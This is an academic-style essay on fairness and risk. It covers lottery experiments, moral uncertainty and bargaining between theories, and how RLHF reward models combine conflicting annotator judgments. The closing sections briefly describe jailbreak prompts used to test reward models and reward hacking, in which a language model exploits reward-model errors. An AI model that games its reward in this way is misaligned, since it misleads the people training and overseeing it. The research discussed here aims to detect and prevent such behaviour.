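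The figure of two-fifths is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if participants had chosen at random, 44% would have appeared to seek inequality, 44% to avoid it, and 12.5% would have chosen the same option twice. Only this last, indifferent group was larger than chance would predict. Of the 236 people who changed their choice, 98 moved by one option, and in the next round the inequality-averse group was slightly larger than the inequality-seeking one. The choices were not entirely random, because a slim majority of participants stayed in the same category with a second partner, while only about a third would have done so by chance. The data are good evidence that villagers did not generally avoid risks that would make them unequal, but weaker evidence that a large share sought inequality. In an earlier experiment that Clist and colleagues discuss, German participants were on average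 averse to unequal results and participants in Papua New Guinea were not.

### Dividing the tickets again after part of the draw

People may also change their view as the outcome of chance becomes known. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, studied this with students in San Diego who divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. The family with the winning ticket would receive $10. A computer had already allocated ten of the twenty tickets, often unequally, and the student allocated the other ten. Students saw photographs of possible recipients but did not know which family was which, so they had no reason to consider either more deserving.

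Suppose the computer has given all its tickets to family A. A student who wants equal chances gives the other ten to family B. The experimenter then reveals that the winning ticket is one of the student's ten, without revealing which, and unexpectedly allows the student to divide them again. If the student changes nothing, B wins. Giving each family five tickets makes their chances equal from that point on, but A's chance over the whole procedure is then 75%, with ½ coming from the computer's tickets and ¼ from the student's.

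The most common pattern, in 44.3% of cases, was for students to equalise the overall chances first and then switch to an even split. They equalised the overall chances and stuck to that in only 17.2% of cases. In those cases they behaved like Machina's parent, who tells the losing child that he has had his chance. Students switched just as often after they had gained experience with both situations.

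Students were also often willing to give up a larger prize to keep their allocation. In one version, the experimenters offered to increase the prize if the student moved all ten of their tickets to the family they had given fewer. If A already held the computer's ten tickets, this meant A would hold all twenty. Students refused an extra 10 cents 75% of the time and an extra $5 47% of the time, although $5 would have increased the prize by half.

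One explanation for the switch is that people want equal overall chances but are later tempted to abandon them. People who notice this tendency in themselves should want to remove the temptation. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let 72 experienced students decide in advance whether to give up the opportunity to revise. Students gave it up 40.6% of the time, kept it 30.2% of the time and were otherwise indifferent. At first sight, this seems to show that a fairly large group regarded the reversal as an error.

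But most of the students who gave up the opportunity to revise were not those who tended to switch. Students who had never revised in the earlier rounds gave it up in more than 65% of decisions, perhaps to avoid having to enter the same answer twice. Students who had always switched from equal overall chances to an even split gave it up only 17% of the time and insisted on keeping it more than half the time. When students chose to keep the opportunity, they used it in 85.4% of cases.

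In another test, 46 students had to say before the draw what the experimenters should do if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. Temptation cannot explain these instructions, because the students did not yet know whether the winning ticket was theirs. Even so, 57% of the instructions were to split the tickets evenly, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule, roughly, to treat people equally now when chance has made their claims unequal. On this view, the students never aimed at equal overall chances but applied the rule to the twenty tickets and later to the ten that could still win. Several wrote that they had used the same reasoning both times, and none mentioned any tension. It is unclear whether they would accept A's 75% chance if they noticed it or had simply failed to work it out. Showing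 students the overall chances before they confirm their instructions would help to distinguish these explanations.

The same attitude could undermine public policies. Voters may think it fair to let everyone buy health insurance while they are well, then think it unfair when people who didn't buy it fall ill and can't afford treatment. If the government helps them pay each time, fewer people will buy insurance.

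### Inequality after people have chosen their risks

Neither Kenyan family had chosen to take part in a lottery. People who take a risk voluntarily may have a weaker claim to help if they lose. Alexander Cappelen, James Konow and colleagues examined this in *Just Luck*, a 2013 experiment. People chose between safe and risky options, and then stakeholders and impartial spectators decided how to redistribute the earnings. Many cared only about whether people had been given the same opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards.

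Many participants also distinguished between differences due to luck and differences due to choice. Suppose two people gamble and only one wins, while a third takes a safe amount. Someone who makes this distinction may divide the winnings equally between the two gamblers but give none to the third person, who chose differently. Such a person accepts neither the view that equal prospects are enough nor the view that all results should be equalised.

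Philosophers distinguish option luck, which comes from a gamble a person chose to take, from brute luck, which does not. In *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), participants voted on how to redistribute earnings that depended on effort, social circumstances and both kinds of luck. The largest group wanted to compensate people for differences in social circumstances and brute luck but not in effort or option luck, as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin had proposed. This group was less generous to unlucky gamblers than most of Cappelen and colleagues' participants were. The votes were not fully impartial, since people who had done badly were more likely to vote in their own interest.

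People also respond differently to risks that come from nature and risks that come from other people. In *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues studied 2,152 participants, comparing risky investments that depended on chance with ones that depended on another person's actions. People accepted significantly less inequality, and redistributed much more, when the risk came from others. Some people left earnings alone, some equalised everything, and some equalised only differences not due to choice. A fourth group, called insurers, always compensated risk-takers who lost, and was especially common when another person had let the risk-taker down. Theories based only on payoffs and their probabilities cannot account for the difference between the two kinds of risk.

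### Expected utility for society

The independence axiom, which makes Diamond's hospital indifferent to tossing a coin, also applies to the lottery tickets. A planner who follows it never strictly prefers to share out the chances, and should accept as little as 10 cents to concentrate the tickets on a family that is no less deserving than the others.

Most of the Kenyan lottery choices contradict this. In Lima, where people set the probabilities themselves, Feldman and López Vargas use a demanding test and classify at least 53% of participants as consistent violators of expected utility theory. Earlier experiments had found such choices in at most about a third of people. Feldman and López Vargas think this was because those experiments offered too few choices in which a fairly selfish person would give the partner a chance. The forced choices in Rotterdam are weaker evidence on this point,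 because people who thought two allocations equally good could not say so and may have used fairness only to break the tie.

So a large share of people, and in several experiments most of them, do not apply expected utility theory to society when the outcomes include only who gets what. Broome's version can still fit their choices, because it counts unfair treatment as part of the outcome and so can rank a draw above a list of student numbers. The main alternatives do not fit all the choices either. A rule that depends only on people's prospects ranks separate lotteries and a random half equally, but 73% of choices favoured the lotteries. Fleurbaey's criterion, which depends only on final results, ranks the random half and the half picked by student number equally. Epstein and Segal's planner takes the first draw into account, but most of the San Diego students ignored it.

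These experiments don't show how a society ought to choose. Harsanyi presented his axioms as requirements of rationality, which people can violate just as they can make mistakes in arithmetic. Andreoni and colleagues say only that they are studying the ethical criteria people actually use. Attema and colleagues go further, citing Konow's view that a normative theory must consider people's actual values if it is meant to guide real allocations.

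The findings bear on the dispute because both sides rely on intuitions about cases. Diamond expected readers to prefer the coin toss, and Harsanyi expected them to find it absurd to reshuffle everyone's genes. The experiments show that Diamond's intuition is common among people with nothing to gain, and that many of them will give up part of the prize to act on it. A utilitarian therefore has to explain why so many people are mistaken. Perhaps lotteries usually protect against favouritism, and people keep the habit of using them even when there is no favouritism to prevent.

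Diamond's supporters also have a problem, because people who valued equal overall chances would not plan in advance to give one family a 75% chance. The preference for a draw may come from a rule about equal treatment at the moment of decision. If so, its popularity doesn't support a theory that ranks whole plans by people's original prospects. A planner who followed public opinion could not keep the overall chances equal, because most people would ask for the families' chances to be equalised before the draw, and most would also ask for an even split afterwards.

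## Moral theories as possibilities or as parties

The two Kenyan families could win or lose $10, so it made sense to ask whether a draw was fair to them. It is less clear what fairness could mean when the scores differ because they come from rival moral theories. Someone unsure which theory is true can treat each one as a possibility and choose as they would under any other risk, or they can treat the theories as parties to a dispute and look for a compromise.

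### Averaging over theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, take the first approach. Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. To calculate it, the chooser multiplies an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by their credence (degree of confidence) in that theory, then adds the results. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates the rule with someone who could lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment.

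| | Kantian ethics (credence ⅓) | Classical utilitarianism (credence ⅔) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

This person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is probably right. Lying would be a serious wrong if Kant was right, while telling the truth would be only slightly worse than lying if the utilitarians are right.

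As with the annotators' scores, averaging requires each theory to score the two acts in a common unit, not just rank them. If we divided the Kantian numbers by 100, the Kantian ranking would stay the same, but lying would score higher overall, by 1 to 0.7. MacAskill and colleagues propose that many theories measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale that exists independently of any of them, and use other rules where an expectation is not well defined.

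Many philosophers doubt that there is such a scale. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, considers someone with equal credence in Kantianism and utilitarianism who could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. If pushing him would save only one or two people, this person should probably obey the Kantian prohibition, but perhaps not if it would save ten thousand. There seems to be a tipping point somewhere in between, say 27.38 lives, but it is hard to see what could make that number correct or how anyone could discover it.

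### Theories in the place of persons

One way to get a scale is to start from judgments about what is better in light of one's uncertainty. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, does this for axiologies, which are theories about what is morally better than what. He proves a theorem that resembles Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, with theories in place of persons. Each theory's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the Pareto condition covers every theory that might be true instead of every person. With a further consistency condition, it follows that the better option is always the one with the higher expected moral value.

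The consistency condition deals with a problem Harsanyi did not have. A theory can have a large weight in the overall ranking because it is probable or because much is at stake if it is true, and the weight alone does not show which. Riedener separates these two reasons by also comparing prospects that specify how probable each theory is, as if God had picked the true one with a random quantum device. The condition requires the values to stay the same when these probabilities change.

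An example from Riedener's *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (2015) illustrates what the theorem achieves. Red has one pill, which can relieve either a man's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain, and he is unsure how much animal pain matters. Suppose the two acts are equally good, given his uncertainty, when he has 80% credence in the view that favours the man and 20% in the view that favours the animal. Then 0.8 times what is at stake under the first view equals 0.2 times what is at stake under the second, so four times as much is at stake under the second. For Riedener, saying that four times as much is at stake means that the two acts are equally good at those credences.

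Red therefore cannot learn from the theorem where the balance lies. Before he can use expected value to work out what to do, he has to make some judgments about what to do. The theorem can still help him, because a few judgments about simple cases fix the scale for all the others.

Harsanyi's Pareto condition is easier to defend when it is applied to theories instead of people. An option that is better under every theory is better whichever theory is true. In contrast, when two people both want a gamble that only one of them can win, an evaluator can object on behalf of whoever will lose. The chooser also applies the same empirical probabilities to every theory, so the theories cannot agree only because they assume different facts, as Mongin's two people did.

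Independence for the overall ranking also looks safer. Diamond rejected independence for society because Bob has a claim to a chance of the kidney. If theories have no claims, tossing a coin between them benefits no one.

The weak point is the premise that every theory obeys the axioms. Harsanyi could treat this as a demand that individuals be rational, but here it restricts which moral theories a person may take seriously. A theory on which no benefit justifies any risk of murder violates the continuity axiom, and Diamond's view violates independence. So the theorem does not cover anyone who has some credence in Diamond's view, which probably includes many people who have read the dispute.

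### Caution about facts and caution about values

Even with a common scale, "expected value" can mean several things. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show this by combining uncertainty about values with uncertainty about facts. Suppose a donor has equal credence in two theories and can fund one of two projects. The first is sure to succeed, but its success is worth 4 under one theory and 0 under the other. The second has an even chance of success, and both theories value success at 4 and failure at 0. Both theories are also averse to risk and treat an even chance of 4 or 0 as only as good as a certain 1. (The square-root rule would give this figure.)

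| Version of expected value | What the donor evaluates under each theory before averaging | Sure success, disputed value | Uncertain success, agreed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The project, including its chance of failure | 2 | 1 |
| Ex post | Each possible outcome | 2 | 2 |
| Ex ante | The whole spread of values, from both kinds of uncertainty | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | For each outcome, the spread of values across theories | 1 | 2 |

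In the standard version, which is taken for granted in most of the literature, the first project is worth 2, the average of 4 and 0. The second is worth 1, because the risk of failure lowers its value to 1 under each theory. The ex ante version combines both kinds of uncertainty first. Each project then offers an even chance of 4 or 0, which is worth 1 under both theories.

A third project is certain to be worth 1.5 under both theories. A donor who follows the standard version prefers the disputed project to this one, and this one to the project that may fail. So the donor is cautious about whether a project will work but not about whether it is worth doing. That looks odd, since the donor is sure that risk aversion is correct. Dietrich and Jabarian note that we may want our overall attitude to risk to match the theories we find credible, which favours the ex ante version here, but they do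 not argue for it in this paper. A defender of the standard version could answer that a theory's risk aversion applies to what may happen in the world, not to the chance that the theory itself is false.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all versions always agree if and only if the donor is certain that a gamble's value is the expected value of its outcomes. Harsanyi's dispute with Sen therefore matters here too. If we define a theory's values by its ranking of gambles, as Riedener does, all versions agree. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen and think that value and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility can differ.

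### Nissan-Rozen's argument and Tarsney's reply

In 2015 the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued against moral hedging, which means weighing moral theories by both our credence in them and their stakes. According to Tarsney, the argument starts from the claim that a theory's numbers only represent its ranking of gambles. Many sets of numbers represent the same ranking, so comparing one theory's numbers with another's would be meaningless.

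A case of Tarsney's, partly inspired by one of Nissan-Rozen's, can illustrate the problem. George can have 100 units of lifetime well-being for certain, or a 10% chance of 2,500 and otherwise nothing. He has 30% credence in a theory that is neutral about risk and values the gamble at 250. He has 70% credence in a theory that values options by the average square root of well-being, which is 5 for the gamble and 10 for the certain option. Multiplying the second theory's values by 10 makes both theories value the certain option at 100. The gamble then has an expected value of 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 50 = 110, so George should take it. But we could instead multiply the square roots by 20 and subtract 100. The certain option is still worth 100, but the gamble is now worth 0 under the second theory, and its expected value falls to 75. George should now refuse the gamble, even though the second theory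 still ranks all gambles in the same order.

Tarsney replies that many theories consist of more than a ranking of gambles. Classical utilitarians begin with the value of pleasure and pain and derive the ranking from it. If comparisons between theories were meaningless, we could not say that the difference between universal happiness and universal agony matters more under one theory than a mild itch does under another. Tarsney also thinks the argument begs the question. If a theory's ranking of gambles can give it a scale, then a ranking of options under moral uncertainty can give several theories a common scale, as in Riedener's theorem.

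Nissan-Rozen also concluded more broadly that nobody can plausibly take moral and empirical uncertainty into account together. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this conclusion depends on a dominance principle that people should not accept if they are unsure how risk-averse to be.

Tarsney's own defence of hedging is moderate because he bases comparisons between theories on what they have in common. Suppose someone has 60% credence that only pleasure is valuable and 40% credence that beauty is valuable too, with one unit of beauty worth one unit of pleasure. Both theories give the same account of why pleasure is good, so it is natural to assume that pleasure is equally good under both. A unit of beauty then has the expected value of 0.4 units of pleasure, and this person should prefer three units of beauty to one of pleasure. Kantianism and utilitarianism may have no such shared account,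 but Tarsney sees no reason why that should rule out hedging in easier cases.

Sometimes the content that two theories share doesn't settle how to compare their scales. Suppose someone has equal credence in utilitarianism and in a prioritarian theory under which benefits to badly off people count twice as much as benefits to others. Tarsney points out that the prioritarian theory could mean either that the badly off count for twice as much as utilitarians think or that everyone else counts for half as much. In the first case, the average weights are 1.5 for the badly off and 1 for others. In the second, they are 1 and 0.75. Benefits to the badly off therefore get 1.5 or about 1.33 times the weight of benefits to others, depending on how we compare the theories. Someone who is unsure which comparison is right should divide their credence between the two.

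Even with a common scale, George still has to choose how to average the values. If he averages the square roots of 250 and 50 instead of the values themselves, the gamble gets 9.69 and the certain option 10. Whichever average he uses, he assumes an answer to the question he is unsure about. Tarsney thinks some principle has to apply whatever people believe, or the question would recur at every level, but he allows that this principle may be quite weak.

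### Giving each theory a share

These difficulties are one reason to treat theories as parties. In the parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, each theory has imaginary delegates in proportion to the chooser's credence in it, and the delegates vote. The delegates act as if the vote were partly random, so even a majority has a reason to bargain for more support. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) consider only the bargaining in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness to the bargaining approach in an early version, but called the question open in the published one.

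Money can be divided between causes. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between a theory that favours global health charities and one that favours future generations. If the donor has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, it seems reasonable to follow the proportionality proposal and give 60% of the money to global health charities and 40% to future generations.

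Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show that it conflicts with expected choiceworthiness. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory under which a dollar for deworming children is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory with the opposite ratio. If d is the percentage of the money that goes to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

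0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

The best choice is to give everything to deworming, which scores 340. The 60–40 split scores 308.

But a cautious gambler would also split the money, so splitting it does not by itself mean treating the theories as parties. If the donor maximises the average square root of the two scores, about 79% goes to deworming. If the donor uses the logarithm instead, 65% does. The exact proportion of 60 to 40 needs a separate justification.

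Kaczmarek and colleagues justify a proportional split with imaginary property rights. Each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory and may spend it or make deals with the other representatives. If the representatives have nothing to gain from a deal, each spends their own share, so the money is split in proportion to the donor's credences.

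Sometimes the representatives do have something to gain. Suppose the donor has equal credence in a theory that favours more births and one that opposes all births. If half of the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the effects cancel out. Both representatives would rather spend all of it on malaria nets, although neither ranks nets first.

When several deals are possible, the model uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two representatives' gains over what they would get without a deal. A deal in which each gains 4 points scores 16, so it beats one in which they gain 2 and 6, which scores 12. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the average logarithm of the gains, so bargaining uses the ε = 1 member of the Atkinson family. The two theories don't need a common unit, because multiplying one theory's numbers by 10 multiplies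 every product by 10 and leaves the best deal unchanged.

### An act that no theory ranks first

Kaczmarek and colleagues test their proposal on a case with the same structure as Jill's choice between three drugs. A mine is flooding, with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. Leaving both shafts open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and partly blocking both kills all the animals. The chooser has equal credence in Peter Singer's view that a canary matters as much as a giraffe and in a view like Shelly Kagan's, that a canary matters a quarter as much.

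| Act | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average if a giraffe has the same value under both | Average if a canary has the same value under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 27 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks in proportion to credence would be the worst choice under both views. To apply bargaining, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that a fair lottery decides which representative chooses if they make no deal. That lottery is worth 15 under Singer's view and 7.5 under Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery under both views, so the representatives agree on it.

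Expected choiceworthiness also favours the compromise, whichever animal serves as the common unit. The two approaches can disagree when the compromise is a little worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues score blocking neither at 16 and 8, slightly less than the survivors they describe are worth. With those scores, bargaining still selects blocking neither, but the averages for that option fall to 12 and 24, so expected choiceworthiness favours shaft B if we equate giraffes and shaft A if we equate canaries. A chooser who has no idea which comparison is right gets a definite answer only from bargaining.

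Bargaining looks much less attractive when no compromise is available. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% in one that forbids it. The theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so the model resorts to a lottery with a 10% chance of pushing him. Among Kaczmarek and colleagues, one finds this result plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They suggest instead doing whatever the lottery would most probably have selected, which here means not pushing the man.

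### Whether a theory can be treated unfairly

Diamond's coin toss gives Bob a chance of a kidney, whereas the trolley lottery gives a theory a chance of being followed and puts the risk on the man on the bridge. If the theory had a claim to its chance, we would have to weigh that claim against his life, which seems absurd. A theory has no welfare to lose, and Tarsney, following MacAskill and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli, says that giving one theory less weight than an equally credible rival does not treat it "unfairly".

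Moral theories also differ from people who bargain in that at most one of several complete, conflicting theories is true. People who bargain all have real interests, but a compromise between theories gives a share to at least one that is false. Suppose one of the donor's two causes is worthless and the donor does not know which. With the 60–40 split, the expected waste is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48% of the money. Giving everything to the more credible cause reduces the expected waste to 40%.

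The idea of an equal say is also ambiguous. MacAskill has defended one proposal, which is to rescale each theory's scores so that all theories have the same variance. Tarsney gives a counterexample in which two theories score ten options and agree that only the first two are reasonable. One theory slightly favours the first option and the other slightly favours the second. If the first theory also gives the tenth option a hugely negative score, equalising the variances makes its preference between the first two count for almost nothing. The chooser must then pick the second option because the theories disagree about an option that nobody would choose.

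Compromise may be a good policy even if no theory has a right to it. The strongest reason is that it keeps an improbable theory from dominating the decision. Suppose a donor has one-in-a-million credence in a religion under which saving a soul is worth as much as saving ten billion lives. A donation that would save one soul is then worth 10,000 lives in expectation, so it beats one that would save a child from malaria. Baker argues that the usual remedies from decision theory fail here. For example, limiting how much value a theory can assign does not help, because the donor may also have some credence in a theory without a limit. In the bargaining model, the religion's representative owns only a millionth of the budget and so can do little harm.

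The drawback of this protection is that a method that ignores the scale of one theory's numbers also ignores real differences in what is at stake. Bargaining recovers some of that information when it covers several decisions at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues report an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in which a woman must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, under which the money matters far more than the killing, and a common-sense theory, under which the killing matters far more than the money. If the theories' representatives bargain over both decisions together, she lets the two die and spends the money on extinction risk, so each representative gets what matters most to them. If they bargain over each decision separately, the result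 is a coin toss both times.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the choice of how many decisions to combine seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the model should cover whatever plans the person can decide on at the time. This is less arbitrary, but it means two people with the same beliefs and the same options may have to act differently because one of them can plan further ahead.

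Compromise is also more stable. In the deworming example, a donor who maximises expected choiceworthiness moves all the money from deworming to soup kitchens when their credence falls from 51% to 49%. Under proportionality, the same change moves 2% of the money. That matters to a foundation that hires staff for years at a time, although it could also include the cost of switching in the expected value.

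Neither stability nor protection against improbable theories requires a split of exactly 60 to 40. The cautious donor who used logarithms gave 65% to deworming, and that policy is about as stable as the 60 to 40 split. The exact proportion comes from the idea that each representative owns a share, which is hard to defend without supposing that theories are owed something.

### When people hold the theories

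The objection that theories have no claims is much weaker when a theory represents the people who believe it. Kaczmarek and colleagues ask what Singer and Kagan would do if they found the flooded mine together, and they cite Toby Ord's work on moral trade, in which people with different values both gain by coordinating. Suppose two donors pool their money, with 60% from the first and 40% from the second. If the whole fund goes to the first donor's cause, the second has a complaint, whether or not her moral theory is true.

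Her complaint has little to do with credence, so the weights should change. Suppose 40% of taxpayers hold a moral view that an official considers only 5% likely to be true. The official can reasonably ask two questions, which need different weights. When she asks which policy is right, the view should count for 5%. When she asks how to share control over public money among the people who paid it, 40% is a better starting point.

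The scores also change their meaning. When others overrule someone who believes that animals have moral standing, she loses a say in a common decision, and perhaps the ability to avoid paying for something she thinks is wrong, but she does not suffer what the animals suffer. The size of her loss need not match how bad the policy is under her theory. Real people can also make binding agreements, so a donor who accepted a compromise last year may owe it to the other donor to keep to it, whereas a single person whose credences have changed owes nothing to the representatives they imagined.

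A compromise that is fair to the donors may still be unfair to the people it affects. The children who need deworming pills and the people who eat at soup kitchens took no part in the bargain, and their needs do not depend on how many donors hold each theory.

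## How reward models combine conflicting judgments

Like the two donors, annotators help decide what other people will get, but they don't bargain with each other. Training settles their disagreements by combining all their comparisons into one score for each answer.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is an example, because developers pool the comparisons anonymously. They prove that with hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another candidate answer.

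The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

A vote count can differ sharply from an average of utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 9 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point. But 80% of users prefer the answer without the grant, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 points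 higher.

The Borda count leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile rank across people, where each person ranks all the candidate answers. An answer that someone ranks last counts the same whether it would annoy them or ruin them. They note that this can also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

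If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the vote count and the average give the same ranking. In general, though, no method that learns only from comparisons is guaranteed to recover the average, because the dissenters' votes against Q look the same whether they reflect a 0 or a 5.

The ranking also depends on which other answers the developers include. Suppose they add four paraphrases of P that everyone finds slightly worse than P. Q still beats each of its rivals 80% of the time. P beats Q only 20% of the time but always beats its four paraphrases, so its average win rate is (0.2 + 4)/5 = 84%. The reward model now ranks P first, although eight of the ten annotators prefer Q. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, because these models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. An annotator who wants P to win can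 exploit the same weakness by voting for poor answers over Q, even if they think Q is better than those answers.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. The rule then becomes Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and the label for P and Q no longer shows that anyone dissented. Coyne thinks a single label is often appropriate if annotators are there to extend the designers' views, and defensible if they are judging a matter of fact, where a majority of fairly reliable judges is likely to be right. But if the developers want to know a community's standards, they need to learn the 80–20 split itself. If annotators have authority as representatives, majority rule is a natural starting point, especially when people who lose one vote can win others.

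### Correcting the count towards the average

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the population's average utility, and cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify that aim. They give an example in which ordinary training favors an answer that lowers average utility. Suppose 70% of users think a new answer is 1 point better than the existing one, and the other 30% think it is 10 points worse. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, users in the first group choose the new answer 73% of the time, and those in the second almost never do. The new answer therefore wins about 51% of comparisons, and the reward model ranks it higher.

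Aouad and colleagues explain the bias as a reweighting of users. When the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, ordinary training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, and each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Training therefore gives a large weight to people who are nearly indifferent, because they choose unpredictably, and a weight close to zero to people with strong preferences, who almost always choose the same way.

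Their correction, the sign estimator, changes the training loss. Ordinary training fits the model to the size of each majority, while the sign estimator only maximizes the number of comparisons in which the model ranks the majority's choice first. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so this method recovers the right ranking. The researchers tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without requiring symmetry. The angle between the estimated preferences and the true average fell from 63° to 41°, and the share of comparisons the model ranked wrongly fell from 12% to 8%.

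The method does not solve the example that motivates it, because 51% is still a majority. The symmetry assumption excludes cases where a small group has much more at stake than everyone else, such as the Pell Grant.

The appeal to Harsanyi is also weaker than it looks. His theorem adds up utilities derived from people's choices between gambles, whereas Aouad and colleagues infer utilities from how consistently people choose between answers. Their model assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so a careful annotator counts as having stronger preferences than a careless one, even if both would benefit equally.

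### Learning a distribution and using its low end

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep the spread of scores. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, either a normal curve or a set of probabilities for evenly spaced scores. In training, the model treats each comparison as if someone had drawn a score at random from each answer's distribution and chosen the answer with the higher one. The distribution represents conflict in the judgments, not a shortage of data, so it need not narrow as comparisons accumulate.

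The researchers tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward model was not given the instruction used for each pair. They then used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

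| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, all data, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, all data, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row ranks answers by their 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding. Harmful answers to jailbreaks score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their distribution extends to very low scores. With this rule, the model ranked the harmful answer higher about half as often as the ordinary reward model did, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. The version with normal curves improved less, ranking the harmful answer higher 20.3% of the time.

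The paper justifies the rule as risk aversion. Fairness would be a poor justification in this experiment, because the conflict was between two instructions, neither of which can be worse off than the other.

A low quantile is a blunt rule for choosing between P and Q. Q scores 0 at any quantile below 20% and 9 at any quantile above it. The rule rejects Q whenever the dissenters' share exceeds the chosen quantile, no matter how far below P's 6 they score it. At the 1% quantile, two dissenters in a hundred are enough to reject Q.

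### One formula for several cautious rules

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) analyses three rules that Coste and colleagues had introduced for such ensembles: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. These rules are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. An answer that exploits one model's error may not fool the others, so disagreement between their scores is a warning sign of reward hacking.

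Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a contest with an imaginary opponent. The opponent may change the probabilities of an answer's possible scores to lower its average, but must pay for moving away from the original probabilities. The payment is 1/b times the KL distance between the new and the old probabilities, so a larger b makes changes cheaper. The opponent's best move is to multiply each score's probability by e^(−br) and rescale the results to add up to 1. The answer's value is then

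V = −(1/b) ln(average of e^(−br)).

This entropic value is the same formula as the Kolm–Pollak equivalent for incomes, with b in place of κ.

For Q with b = 0.2, the opponent raises the probability of a 0 from 20% to 60%. This lowers the average to 3.58, and adding the opponent's penalty of 1.93 gives Q an entropic value of 5.51. P stays at 6 because all its scores are the same, so P is better. With b = 0.1, the penalty for any given change doubles and Q's value is 6.44, so Q is better. The choice switches at b ≈ 0.149.

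As b approaches 0, any change becomes too expensive and the formula gives the average. As b grows without limit, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst score, and the formula gives the minimum. The variance rule comes from writing the formula as a series:

V = average − (b/2) × variance + (b²/6) × third central moment − …

If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term in the series after the variance is zero, so the variance rule is exact. Otherwise, the rule leaves out those terms.

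| b | Entropic value of Q | Value of Q if the series stops at the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| 0.2 | 5.51 | 5.90 |
| 0.5 | 3.13 | 3.96 |
| 1.2 | 1.34 | −0.58 |

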